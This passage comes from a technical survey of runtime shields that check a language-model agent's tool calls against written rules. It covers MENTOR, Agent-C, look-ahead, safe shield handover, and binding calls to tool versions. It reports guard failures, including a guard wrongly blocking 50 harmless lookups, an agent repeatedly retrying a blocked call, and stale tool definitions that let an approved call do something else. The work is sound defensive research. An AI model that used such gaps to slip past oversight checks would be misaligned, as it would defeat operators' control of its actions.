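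They also disabled moves at random in more than 200 games. In most games, the old template still worked with 30 per cent of the moves disabled. That result is too optimistic for tools, because a server withdraws the same action in every state at once. In the share-link table, `close_link` accounts for 6 of the 30 combinations of state and call. Disabling six combinations at random has about a 37 per cent chance of removing the only allowed call from at least one row. Withdrawing `close_link` always leaves two rows with no allowed call.

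*Follow the STARs* (2025, conference version 2026) turned templates into runtime shields for learned controllers. The shields adapt while running when the rules change or when a machine loses an actuator, a part that carries out commands. They enforce safety requirements by setting the probability of unsafe actions to zero, and progress requirements by raising the probability of actions that fulfil an outstanding one.

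### MENTOR, a shield for tool-using language models

Anand and Schmuck then worked with Chatzi and Raha on MENTOR, which applies the same method to language-model agents that follow a written manual, such as a company's travel rules. MENTOR covers all four jobs, and language models do much of the work an engineer would otherwise do.

Three models draft the rules. A translator reads the manual and the tool schema and writes temporal rules and limits on arguments. An evaluator writes test runs and marks each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares the draft's verdicts with those marks and sends any disagreement back to the translator, which either revises the draft or contests the mark. An orchestrator resolves any remaining disagreements by checking the manual. The loop ends when the verdicts and marks agree or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues caution that agreement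 is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof.

A program then builds a game from the temporal rules. Each agent position records which requirements the rest of the run must still meet. The agent may call any tool in the schema or `done`, which ends the task. The template marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes breaking one later unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps fulfil an outstanding obligation. In the travel example, `done` is unsafe until a booking has succeeded.

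The game covers only the choice of tool. A separate solver checks the arguments. It also uses the record of earlier calls, and if it rejects a value, it searches for one that would pass. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't unlock a booking to Montreal. The labelling model reads free-text results and turns the user's request into the fixed terms that the rules use.

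MENTOR can deliver its verdicts in two ways. The prompt shield returns a message with the relevant rule and a call that would be allowed. The token shield acts as the model writes the call, ruling out tokens that could only lead to an unsafe tool name and favouring those that lead to a progressing one. It needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers rarely give in full.

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. The table shows results for two commercial models with the prompt shield on the MANTRA benchmark.

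| Domain | Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (e.g. installing software) | 47 | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Treating patients | 43 | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Online shop | 57 | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 44 | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so Haiku's gain in the shop is too small to mean much. MENTOR seems to make these agents more consistent rather than more capable. In the airline domain, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed in all five runs rose by 27 points, but the share it completed at least once fell from 73 to 70 per cent.

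These pass rates are also well short of the certainty that a proof suggests. A run fails if the agent never finishes its task, or if the drafted rules or the labels are wrong. On MANTRA, MENTOR also stops refusing `done` after 25 calls so that every run can end, which means an agent can finish with a duty unfulfilled. If that duty is something like closing a public link, an operator would have to hand the task to a person at that point.

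### Agents that repeat blocked calls

MENTOR's advice matters because an agent that receives only refusals may get stuck. Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other guards on open-weights models: AgentSpec, which enforces written rules; Progent, whose rules check each call's arguments; and DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call. With Alibaba's Qwen3 in the airline domain, 46 per cent of single runs succeeded without a guard, 51 per cent with AgentSpec, 45 per cent with Progent, 37 per cent with DynaGuard and 75 per cent with MENTOR's prompt shield. With the larger Qwen3.6, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR in two of the four domains.

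A guard can prevent breaches and still leave the user's request unfulfilled. In one task, a user asks for a business-class seat that the manual forbids, and the agent should book economy instead. AgentSpec blocked the business booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and five runs ended with no booking. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row from Google's Gemma 4, including simple lookups, because it wrongly concluded that the agent needed the user's confirmation before doing anything.

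The prompt shield's advice doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, tried to give a patient milk without checking the inventory. The prompt shield blocked the call and told it to check the inventory first. Llama made other calls, tried the milk again and ended the run with the patient untreated. With the token shield, which kept it from writing the blocked call, Llama checked the inventory, found cheese and completed the treatment.

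### What MENTOR costs, and what a new tool would add

Anand and colleagues drafted the rules with Claude Opus 5, once for each manual, through a $100-a-month subscription. They don't report how long the games took to build or solve. The labelling model costs between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task with GPT-4.1, and about a fifth of that with its smaller version. Their fine-tuned open-weights model does the same job with no fee per task.

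They describe the delay as negligible, which is true of the prompt shield. In the operations domain, Llama took 0.59 seconds per proposed call without a shield, 0.73 with the prompt shield, and 2.26 with the token shield. The token shield's delay is noticeable with a fast model like Llama, but Qwen3 took about ten seconds per call in every case.

The shield needs to be computed only once as long as the tool schema stays the same. MENTOR's rules use facts about calls to specific named tools. For example, "the agent has booked a flight on this route" becomes true only through a call to `book_flight`. If the airline server added `book_charter`, a call to it would make none of the facts true, so the rules would treat it like `wait`, and the ban on flights under 500 kilometres would not apply. Default-deny would prevent this, but the agent could never use the new tool.

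To admit `book_charter` properly, the operator would have to redo most of the offline work. The rules need new facts, a way to read the route from the new tool's arguments, and limits on those arguments. If the tool replies in free text, the labelling model needs a set of labels for those replies. The program then has to rebuild the game with one more action and compute a new template. The operator could probably keep the labelling model, because Anand and colleagues found that their trained version worked on domains it wasn't trained on. They didn't test MENTOR with a changing tool set.

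Redrafting could also damage rules that already work, because the result depends on which model writes them. With rules by Claude Opus 5, Llama succeeded in all three runs on 38 per cent of the operations tasks, compared with 9 per cent with rules by a Claude Sonnet model and 47 per cent with rules by GPT-5.5. In the shop domain, it managed 28 per cent with Opus 5's rules and 9 per cent with GPT-5.5's. An operator who adds a tool should therefore keep the old rules where possible and ask the model only for the additions. The evaluator's test runs are also worth keeping, so that a program can check each new draft against them before it replaces the old one.

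### Checking each call without solving a game

An operator can avoid building and solving a game by checking each proposed call against the record of what has happened so far. Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025), works this way. The operator writes rules with terms such as "before" and "after". One rule lets a customer-service agent open an order only after it has looked up the customer by email and found that the order belongs to that customer. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether adding it to the record would break any rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model write another call, until one passes or the retries run out.

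On a benchmark of shop and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks with it. Kamath and colleagues define the tool set as fixed, but a new tool would require little more than new rules, since Agent-C has no game to rebuild.

For rules that only forbid actions, this method loses nothing. If the agent can always make some harmless call such as `wait`, every safe state is a winning state, so the shield can check whether a call breaks a rule instead of whether it leaves the winning region. The check must still cover every possible outcome, since a call may do more than its arguments suggest. An operator whose rules are all of this kind doesn't need a game solver, however often the tools change.

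Agent-C doesn't guarantee that an allowed call will remain because, like Amazon's temporal policies, it doesn't check what the agent will have to do later. It would let the agent open a link after the server had withdrawn `close_link`, or pay an invoice under a legal hold, and the retries would later run out with no allowed call left. A shield blocks both the opening and the payment, because the game it is computed from includes the later steps.

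### Looking a few steps ahead

Bounded look-ahead falls between these approaches. Before allowing a call, a program explores what could happen over the next h calls and blocks the proposed call if the environment could force a violation within them. This suits games too large to solve, since the program examines only the states near the current one. According to Corsi and colleagues, shields built this way guarantee safety only for h steps.

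Looking h calls ahead, counting the proposed one, gives the same verdicts as stopping the winning-region loop after h − 1 rounds. In the share-link example without `close_link`, the loop discards states in two rounds, so looking three calls ahead gives the right answer, while looking only two ahead wrongly allows `open_link`. If Rule 2 allowed 20 calls for closing a link, the program would have to look 21 calls ahead. An operator can trust a short look-ahead if every deadline is short and no chain of forced moves is longer, but checking this may require the full computation.

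Look-ahead doesn't always take less computation either. With 50 tools and three outcomes per tool, each call has 150 possible continuations. Looking three calls ahead gives 3,375,000 sequences, more than five times the number of transitions in the example game. A program can merge sequences that reach the same state, but for a game the size of the example, the operator may as well solve the full game once.

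Pandya and Wakankar instead use look-ahead to reduce how much the shield interferes with the controller. Their shield first computes all safe outputs, then picks the one expected to differ least from the controller's choices over the next H steps. If H is too small, the shield interferes more than it needs to, but it never breaks the rule.

### How often an operator would recompute

If Bharti's registry figure of 11.9 per cent over 30 days applied to each server, about 2.4 of an agent's 20 servers would change in an average month (0.119 × 20 = 2.38). If the servers were a random sample and changed independently, a month with no changes would occur about once a year.

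The figure could be too high for an established agent, because a small minority of servers accounted for most of the registry changes, and new servers changed most. Many changes, such as a corrected web link, also have no effect on any tool. The true rate could also be higher, because a developer can rewrite a server's tools without changing its registry entry, and the figure counts a server only once however many times it changes in the month.

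Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee studied 39 packages that had 604 releases in about 20 months. That rate suggests a higher number, roughly 15 releases a month for 20 packages. An agent's tools would likely change less often than that, because the researchers probably chose packages that developers update often, many releases don't change the tools, and a locally installed package changes only when the operator updates it. An operator with 20 servers might reasonably plan for 2 to 15 changes a month, then replace that range with a count from the agent's own saved tool lists.

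If the shield's region depends only on core tools, the operator has to recompute the shield only when a core tool or a rule changes, or when a tool has an effect outside the vocabulary. Even 15 recomputations of the example game a month would take a few seconds in total, but reading 15 releases closely enough to say what each changed tool can do could take a person several days.

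## Switching shields while the agent is working

A recomputed shield can be correct and still fail when the operator installs it, because its guarantee covers only agents that start in its winning region. Suppose the office agent has a public link open and must close it with its next call when the storage server withdraws `close_link`. The recomputed shield covers only the two states without an open link, so its table has no row for the agent's current state. The agent has no allowed call, and the link stays open past its deadline.

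A handover is the replacement of one shield by another in the middle of a task. It is safe if the agent's current state lies in the new shield's winning region, because the new shield's proof applies from that moment on. The environment can force a violation from any other state, whichever shield the operator installs. The safety of a handover therefore depends on when it happens, which the operator can choose for only some changes. A company decides when its own new rule takes effect, but an outside server may withdraw a tool without warning.

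### The steps of a safe switch

The procedure below follows from that condition. It does not come from a published paper, though researchers have described most of the steps separately. The operator computes the new shield while the old one keeps running, and then the switch goes as follows:

1. The checkpoint stops admitting calls.
2. It waits for the calls already in flight to finish.
3. A program translates the record of the agent's past calls into a state of the new shield.
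4. The program tests whether that state is in the new winning region.
5. If it is, the checkpoint installs the new shield and admits calls again. If not, the checkpoint goes back to the old shield, keeps any new tools blocked, and repeats the test after a later call.

The checkpoint has to put events in an exact order, or a call could get through during the switch. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) built a gateway that admits calls and retires old tool versions through the same ordered transactions. The gateway either admits a call before the retirement starts and keeps it on the old version, or rejects it.

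Waiting for calls in flight can take a long time. The gateway keeps a tool version in a "draining" state until it has determined how every admitted call ended, and a call that timed out may still have taken effect. An operator who can't wait can track every state the agent might be in and switch only if all of them are winning. If `close_link` timed out, for example, the link may be open or closed, and both states have to be winning.

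Translation is trivial if the new shield tracks the same facts as the old one. Otherwise the program needs the log of past calls. If the operator adds the reverse of Rule 1, for example, the old shield's state doesn't record whether the agent has sent anything outside, but the log does. Without a log, the program has to assume that the agent has. *Morpheus* (2015) describes the same step for programs that control computer networks. A programmer writes a function that converts the old controller's stored state for the new one, and the paper reports that such functions are relatively simple.

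Translation is also necessary when a server goes away and comes back. Suppose the storage server goes offline while a link is open, the operator removes that server's part of the shield, and the server later returns. If the operator reinstalls the part in its starting state, "no link", the shield will never make the agent close the old link. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) models loading and unloading tools as actions that change the agent's own set of possible actions, and shows why unloading a module and loading it again may not restore the earlier state.

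### When the old shield can stay in place

If the switch has to wait, the old shield must keep the agent safe in the meantime. Whether it can do so depends on what changed.

| Change | Is the current state in the new region? | Can the operator keep the old shield? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool added | Always | Yes, with the new tool blocked |
| Tool withdrawn | Not always | Only if every row still has an allowed call |
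| Tool altered | Not always | Only if every row still has an allowed call with the altered tool blocked |
| Rule added | Not always | Yes, but nothing enforces the new rule until the switch |

Adding a tool without removing or changing others always passes the test, because it never shrinks the winning region. This holds even if the tool introduces a new fact, such as "a message is pending", because no message can be pending before the agent first calls the tool. The operator needs the old shield only while computing the new one.

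After a tool is withdrawn, the operator should switch shields immediately if the current state passes the check, because the old shield still allows `open_link`. If the state fails, keeping the old shield doesn't help, because its table relies on a tool that no longer exists.

Waiting does help when the operator controls the timing. Suppose the company plans to retire `close_link` itself. Rule 2 makes the agent close every link within two calls, so under the old shield the agent reaches a state without an open link after at most two calls, and the checkpoint can switch there. Other rules may let the agent stay outside the new region indefinitely. The operator can then compute a way in, starting from the states where a switch would succeed and working outward:

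R₀ = the states of the old region whose translation lies in the new region

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ { s in the old region : T(s, a) ⊆ Rᵢ for at least one available call a }

If the current state is in Rᵢ, the shield can steer the agent into R₀ within i calls by allowing only calls that lead to an earlier set. In the share-link example, R₀ contains the two states without an open link and R₁ contains all six, so one call is enough. This is the standard computation for forcing a visit to a target, applied to handover.

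### The rule for robots

Corsi and colleagues' simulated robot switches shields at every step, because each move may bring a new obstacle into the small square that it can see. The shield for the new view may have no safe action at the robot's position.

Their solution is to treat everything outside the visible square as unsafe. Each shield includes an artificial fence around the square and must keep the robot inside the fence forever. After each move, a program computes the shield for the new view and adopts it only if its domain (the states in which it allows some action) includes the robot's current state. Otherwise the robot keeps the old shield together with the old picture of its surroundings. In their illustration, the robot takes an allowed step to the right and an obstacle appears in the square. The new shield has no safe action, because its manoeuvre would need the whole square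 to be clear. The old shield still has a safe action, because the obstacle is in an area that it already treated as unsafe.

Corsi and colleagues prove that if no obstacle moves, every action the shield allows leads to a safe state, and the robot always has an allowed action afterwards. That action comes either from the new shield, if it covers the robot's state, or from the old one, if it is still valid. The theorem does not guarantee that a new shield will ever take over.

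The proof carries over to tools if the operator replaces "everything outside the square" with "every tool without an entry in the table". Default-deny then serves as the fence. Instead of assuming that obstacles don't move, the proof assumes that the tools in the old shield's table keep working as the model describes. Adding tools satisfies this assumption, but a server breaks it by withdrawing or rewriting a tool in that table. A shield whose region depends only on core tools needs a handover only when a core tool or a rule changes.

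### Rules for the transition itself

When control engineers update a running system, they treat the transition as part of the problem. *Assured and correct dynamic update of controllers* covers changes to a system's requirements, its interface and the assumptions about its environment. For an agent, a change of tools is a change to the interface. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) describes a method that computes a controller for the transition and guarantees that the system will reach a state where the switch can be made correctly.

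Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, applied the method to drones that receive a new mission in flight. They describe an update with four events:

- `hotSwap`: the new controller takes over from the old one.
- `reconfig`: the drone's equipment changes, for example by loading a new software module.
- `stopOld`: the old rules stop being guaranteed.
- `startNew`: the new rules start being guaranteed.

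Since `hotSwap` can happen at any moment, the new controller needs a plan for every state the drone might be in. Each plan must ensure that the other three events eventually happen. The operator also supplies a transition requirement, a rule about the order of these events and what may happen between them. The standard requirement is that the old rules never stop before the new ones start, so at least one set is always in force.

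In one example, a delivery drone is carrying two packages when a new rule forbids carrying three at once. Switching immediately would make it break that rule at its next stop, where it would have to pick up another package but could no longer drop off the first two. The new controller therefore has the drone drop off the two packages under the old rules and pick up the next one before it switches to the new rules.

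Sometimes there is no suitable moment to switch. In another example, a drone patrols the left side of an area and may not enter the right side, and the new mission reverses this. The drone can never satisfy both sets of rules at once, so the update has no solution under the standard requirement. Zudaire and colleagues make the update possible with a looser requirement that allows a gap between the old rules and the new, during which the drone must stay on the bottom row of the map.

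The accounting agent can have the same problem. Suppose the lawyers impose a legal hold just after a payment, when the agent must still write a log entry that the hold forbids. If the hold may take effect one call later, the agent can write the entry first, and the standard requirement is enough. If the hold must take effect immediately, the update has no solution. The earlier condition, that the lawyers impose holds only between payments, is also a transition requirement.

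### Duties that outlive the old rules

The standard requirement doesn't ensure that the agent completes duties left unfinished when the old rules stop. If the operator replaces Rule 2 with an unrelated rule while a link is open, a new controller can satisfy the requirement and leave the link open forever. Zudaire and colleagues let the operator write such duties into the transition requirement by hand.

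*Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) carries unfinished duties over to the new system automatically. Its logic, LiveLTL, makes the new system finish whatever the old rules already required, as long as it can do so in finite time. A monitor runs beside the old system and records these duties. For the office agent, a link opened before the update would still have to be closed within its two calls, even if the new rules never mention links.

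Under LiveLTL's definitions, however, a prohibition of the form "from now on, never" stops applying at the update, and the new rules apply only to events after it. If an agent reads customer records, receives a new shield and then sends a message outside, it breaks neither the old copy of Rule 1 nor the new one. The operator therefore has to carry the fact "tainted" over to the new shield separately. Zudaire and colleagues write their rules over facts that depend on the whole history of events, so a fact such as "has read the records" stays true after the switch.

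Finkbeiner and colleagues distinguish updates that suit one known history from universal updates, which are correct whenever they happen. In the worst case, computing either kind takes time doubly exponential in the length of the rules, as ordinary synthesis from such formulas does. In their experiments, universal updates took little extra time to compute, but four of the updates they tried had no universal solution. One changed the receiver in a communication protocol and was possible for only 3 of the 9 sets of outstanding duties. Others involved an arbiter, a program that shares a resource among clients. The old arbiter could owe a client a grant that the new rules forbade because the client hadn't requested it since the update. The accounting agent faces the same kind of conflict if it owes a log entry when a hold begins.

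### A call checked against one definition and run against another

The switch procedure assumes that the checkpoint detects tool changes. If the tool list is stale, that assumption fails and a single call can do damage. Suppose the shield allows a call to `open_link` and the checkpoint holds it for a manager's approval. If the server's developer changes the default folder before the approval, as in the earlier example, the manager approves a link to brochures but the server publishes customer records.

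Kim and Kang reproduced this failure with unmodified releases of real tools. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 of GitHub's server both accept a `create_repository` call that doesn't specify privacy, but 1.3.0 creates a public repository and 1.4.0 creates a private one. If a model reads the newer definition and the operator's system then sends the call to the older version, for example after a rollback, the repository is public.

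A notice from the server that its tools have changed doesn't necessarily help. Kim and Kang tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted OpenAI model. After the model wrote a call, they held it for permission, changed the tool's default, and sent a notice that the tool list had changed. The software kept the call as written, and all 12 held calls had the new effect.

In other cases, a tool's behavior changes but its definition does not. Two versions of the database server DBHub have the same relevant tool definition, but a call that can alter the database in the older version's read-only mode is refused by the newer version. Fetching the tool list again would not reveal the difference.

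### Binding each call to a definition

One remedy is to attach the definition hash to each call, so that the gateway in front of the server can refuse a call written for a different version. A standard Model Context Protocol call has no field for this hash, so both ends need an extension. Kim and Kang's gateway issues a signed credential for each tool, covering its definition and the exact build of the program behind it, so the credential also catches changes like DBHub's. The agent's software adds the credential to the call without showing it to the model, and a final check just before the call takes effect confirms that the right build is running.

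Refusing every call whose version has been retired is safe, but it also blocks calls that could safely run on another version. In one experiment, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server was retired while six approved calls were waiting. Three of them explicitly set the repository to private, and three left the setting out. Running all six on version 1.3.0 would have made three repositories public, and refusing all six would have meant writing and approving every call again. Kim and Kang's system analysed what each call would do on version 1.3.0, then completed the three explicit calls and stopped the rest.

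For this to work, the system must approve the replacement version when the model writes the call, and it uses the replacement only after the old version has fully retired. A version certified later can serve only new calls. Like an effect label, the analysis gives an upper bound on what the replacement may do. It therefore suits Rule 1 better than Rule 2, since a replacement for `close_link` that did nothing would stay within the bound but leave the link open.

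Binding added about 0.03 milliseconds per call on one machine, and the final check added a median of 0.32 milliseconds. With the gateway and its registry spread over three machines, the median delay was 10.42 milliseconds, and at 32 simultaneous requests the system handled about 63 per cent as much traffic as a comparable unprotected system. A larger obstacle is that the final check has to run next to the tool. An operator can install it on servers the company runs, but an outside provider would have to cooperate. A refused call also counts as a failed one, so T has to include refusal among the outcomes of each bound tool.

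### Freezing the tool set for a task

An operator can instead save the tool list when a task starts and use that list, with one shield, until the task ends. Tools added during the task become available in the next one, so the operator never has to switch shields mid-task. An agent that relies on tools that appear after login has to log in before the task begins.

Freezing the client's tool list is enough for locally installed tools, which change only when the operator updates them. It doesn't freeze a remote server, which has to keep the old version running for as long as any task uses it. Kim and Kang's design comes close, with a state in which a version is no longer listed but still runs calls that a model wrote earlier. To support frozen tasks, the server would also have to accept new calls from tasks that began with the old list.

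Freezing also delays security fixes. A long task that began with the older DBHub would keep using a version that can alter data even in read-only mode. The operator needs a way to end a frozen task early. Ending it safely requires first bringing the agent to a state with no outstanding duties, as the steering computation does. An ordinary task should also end only in such a state. If the next task inherits the agent's context or notes, it must also inherit the tainted state.

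### Refusing calls when the list has expired

A checkpoint can also refuse calls once the tool list has passed its freshness time, until the client fetches a new one. This is stricter than the protocol, which lets clients keep using a stale list if they cannot fetch a new one. Only older servers should send lists without a freshness time, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching* tells clients to treat those lists as stale immediately. With such a server, the checkpoint would have to fetch the list before every call.

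Expiry limits how long a changed definition can go unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent the race, because the server can still change the tool before the list expires or between a fetch and the call. Prompting the model to be careful is no substitute for expiry. In eight trials where Kim and Kang's prompts told models to reread the tool's definition, the client never fetched the list again.

If the checkpoint detects a change late, the agent's recorded state may also be wrong. If `close_link` changed after the last good fetch, any link recorded as closed since then may still be open. The program that translates the history must include that possibility, and the new shield may fail the test as a result.

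Like blocking a changed tool, strict expiry can cause a violation. This can happen if the server's list request fails when the agent has one call left to close a link. The checkpoint should therefore exempt a tool that the agent needs to fulfil a duty, provided that no version of the tool could do more harm than leaving the duty unfulfilled.
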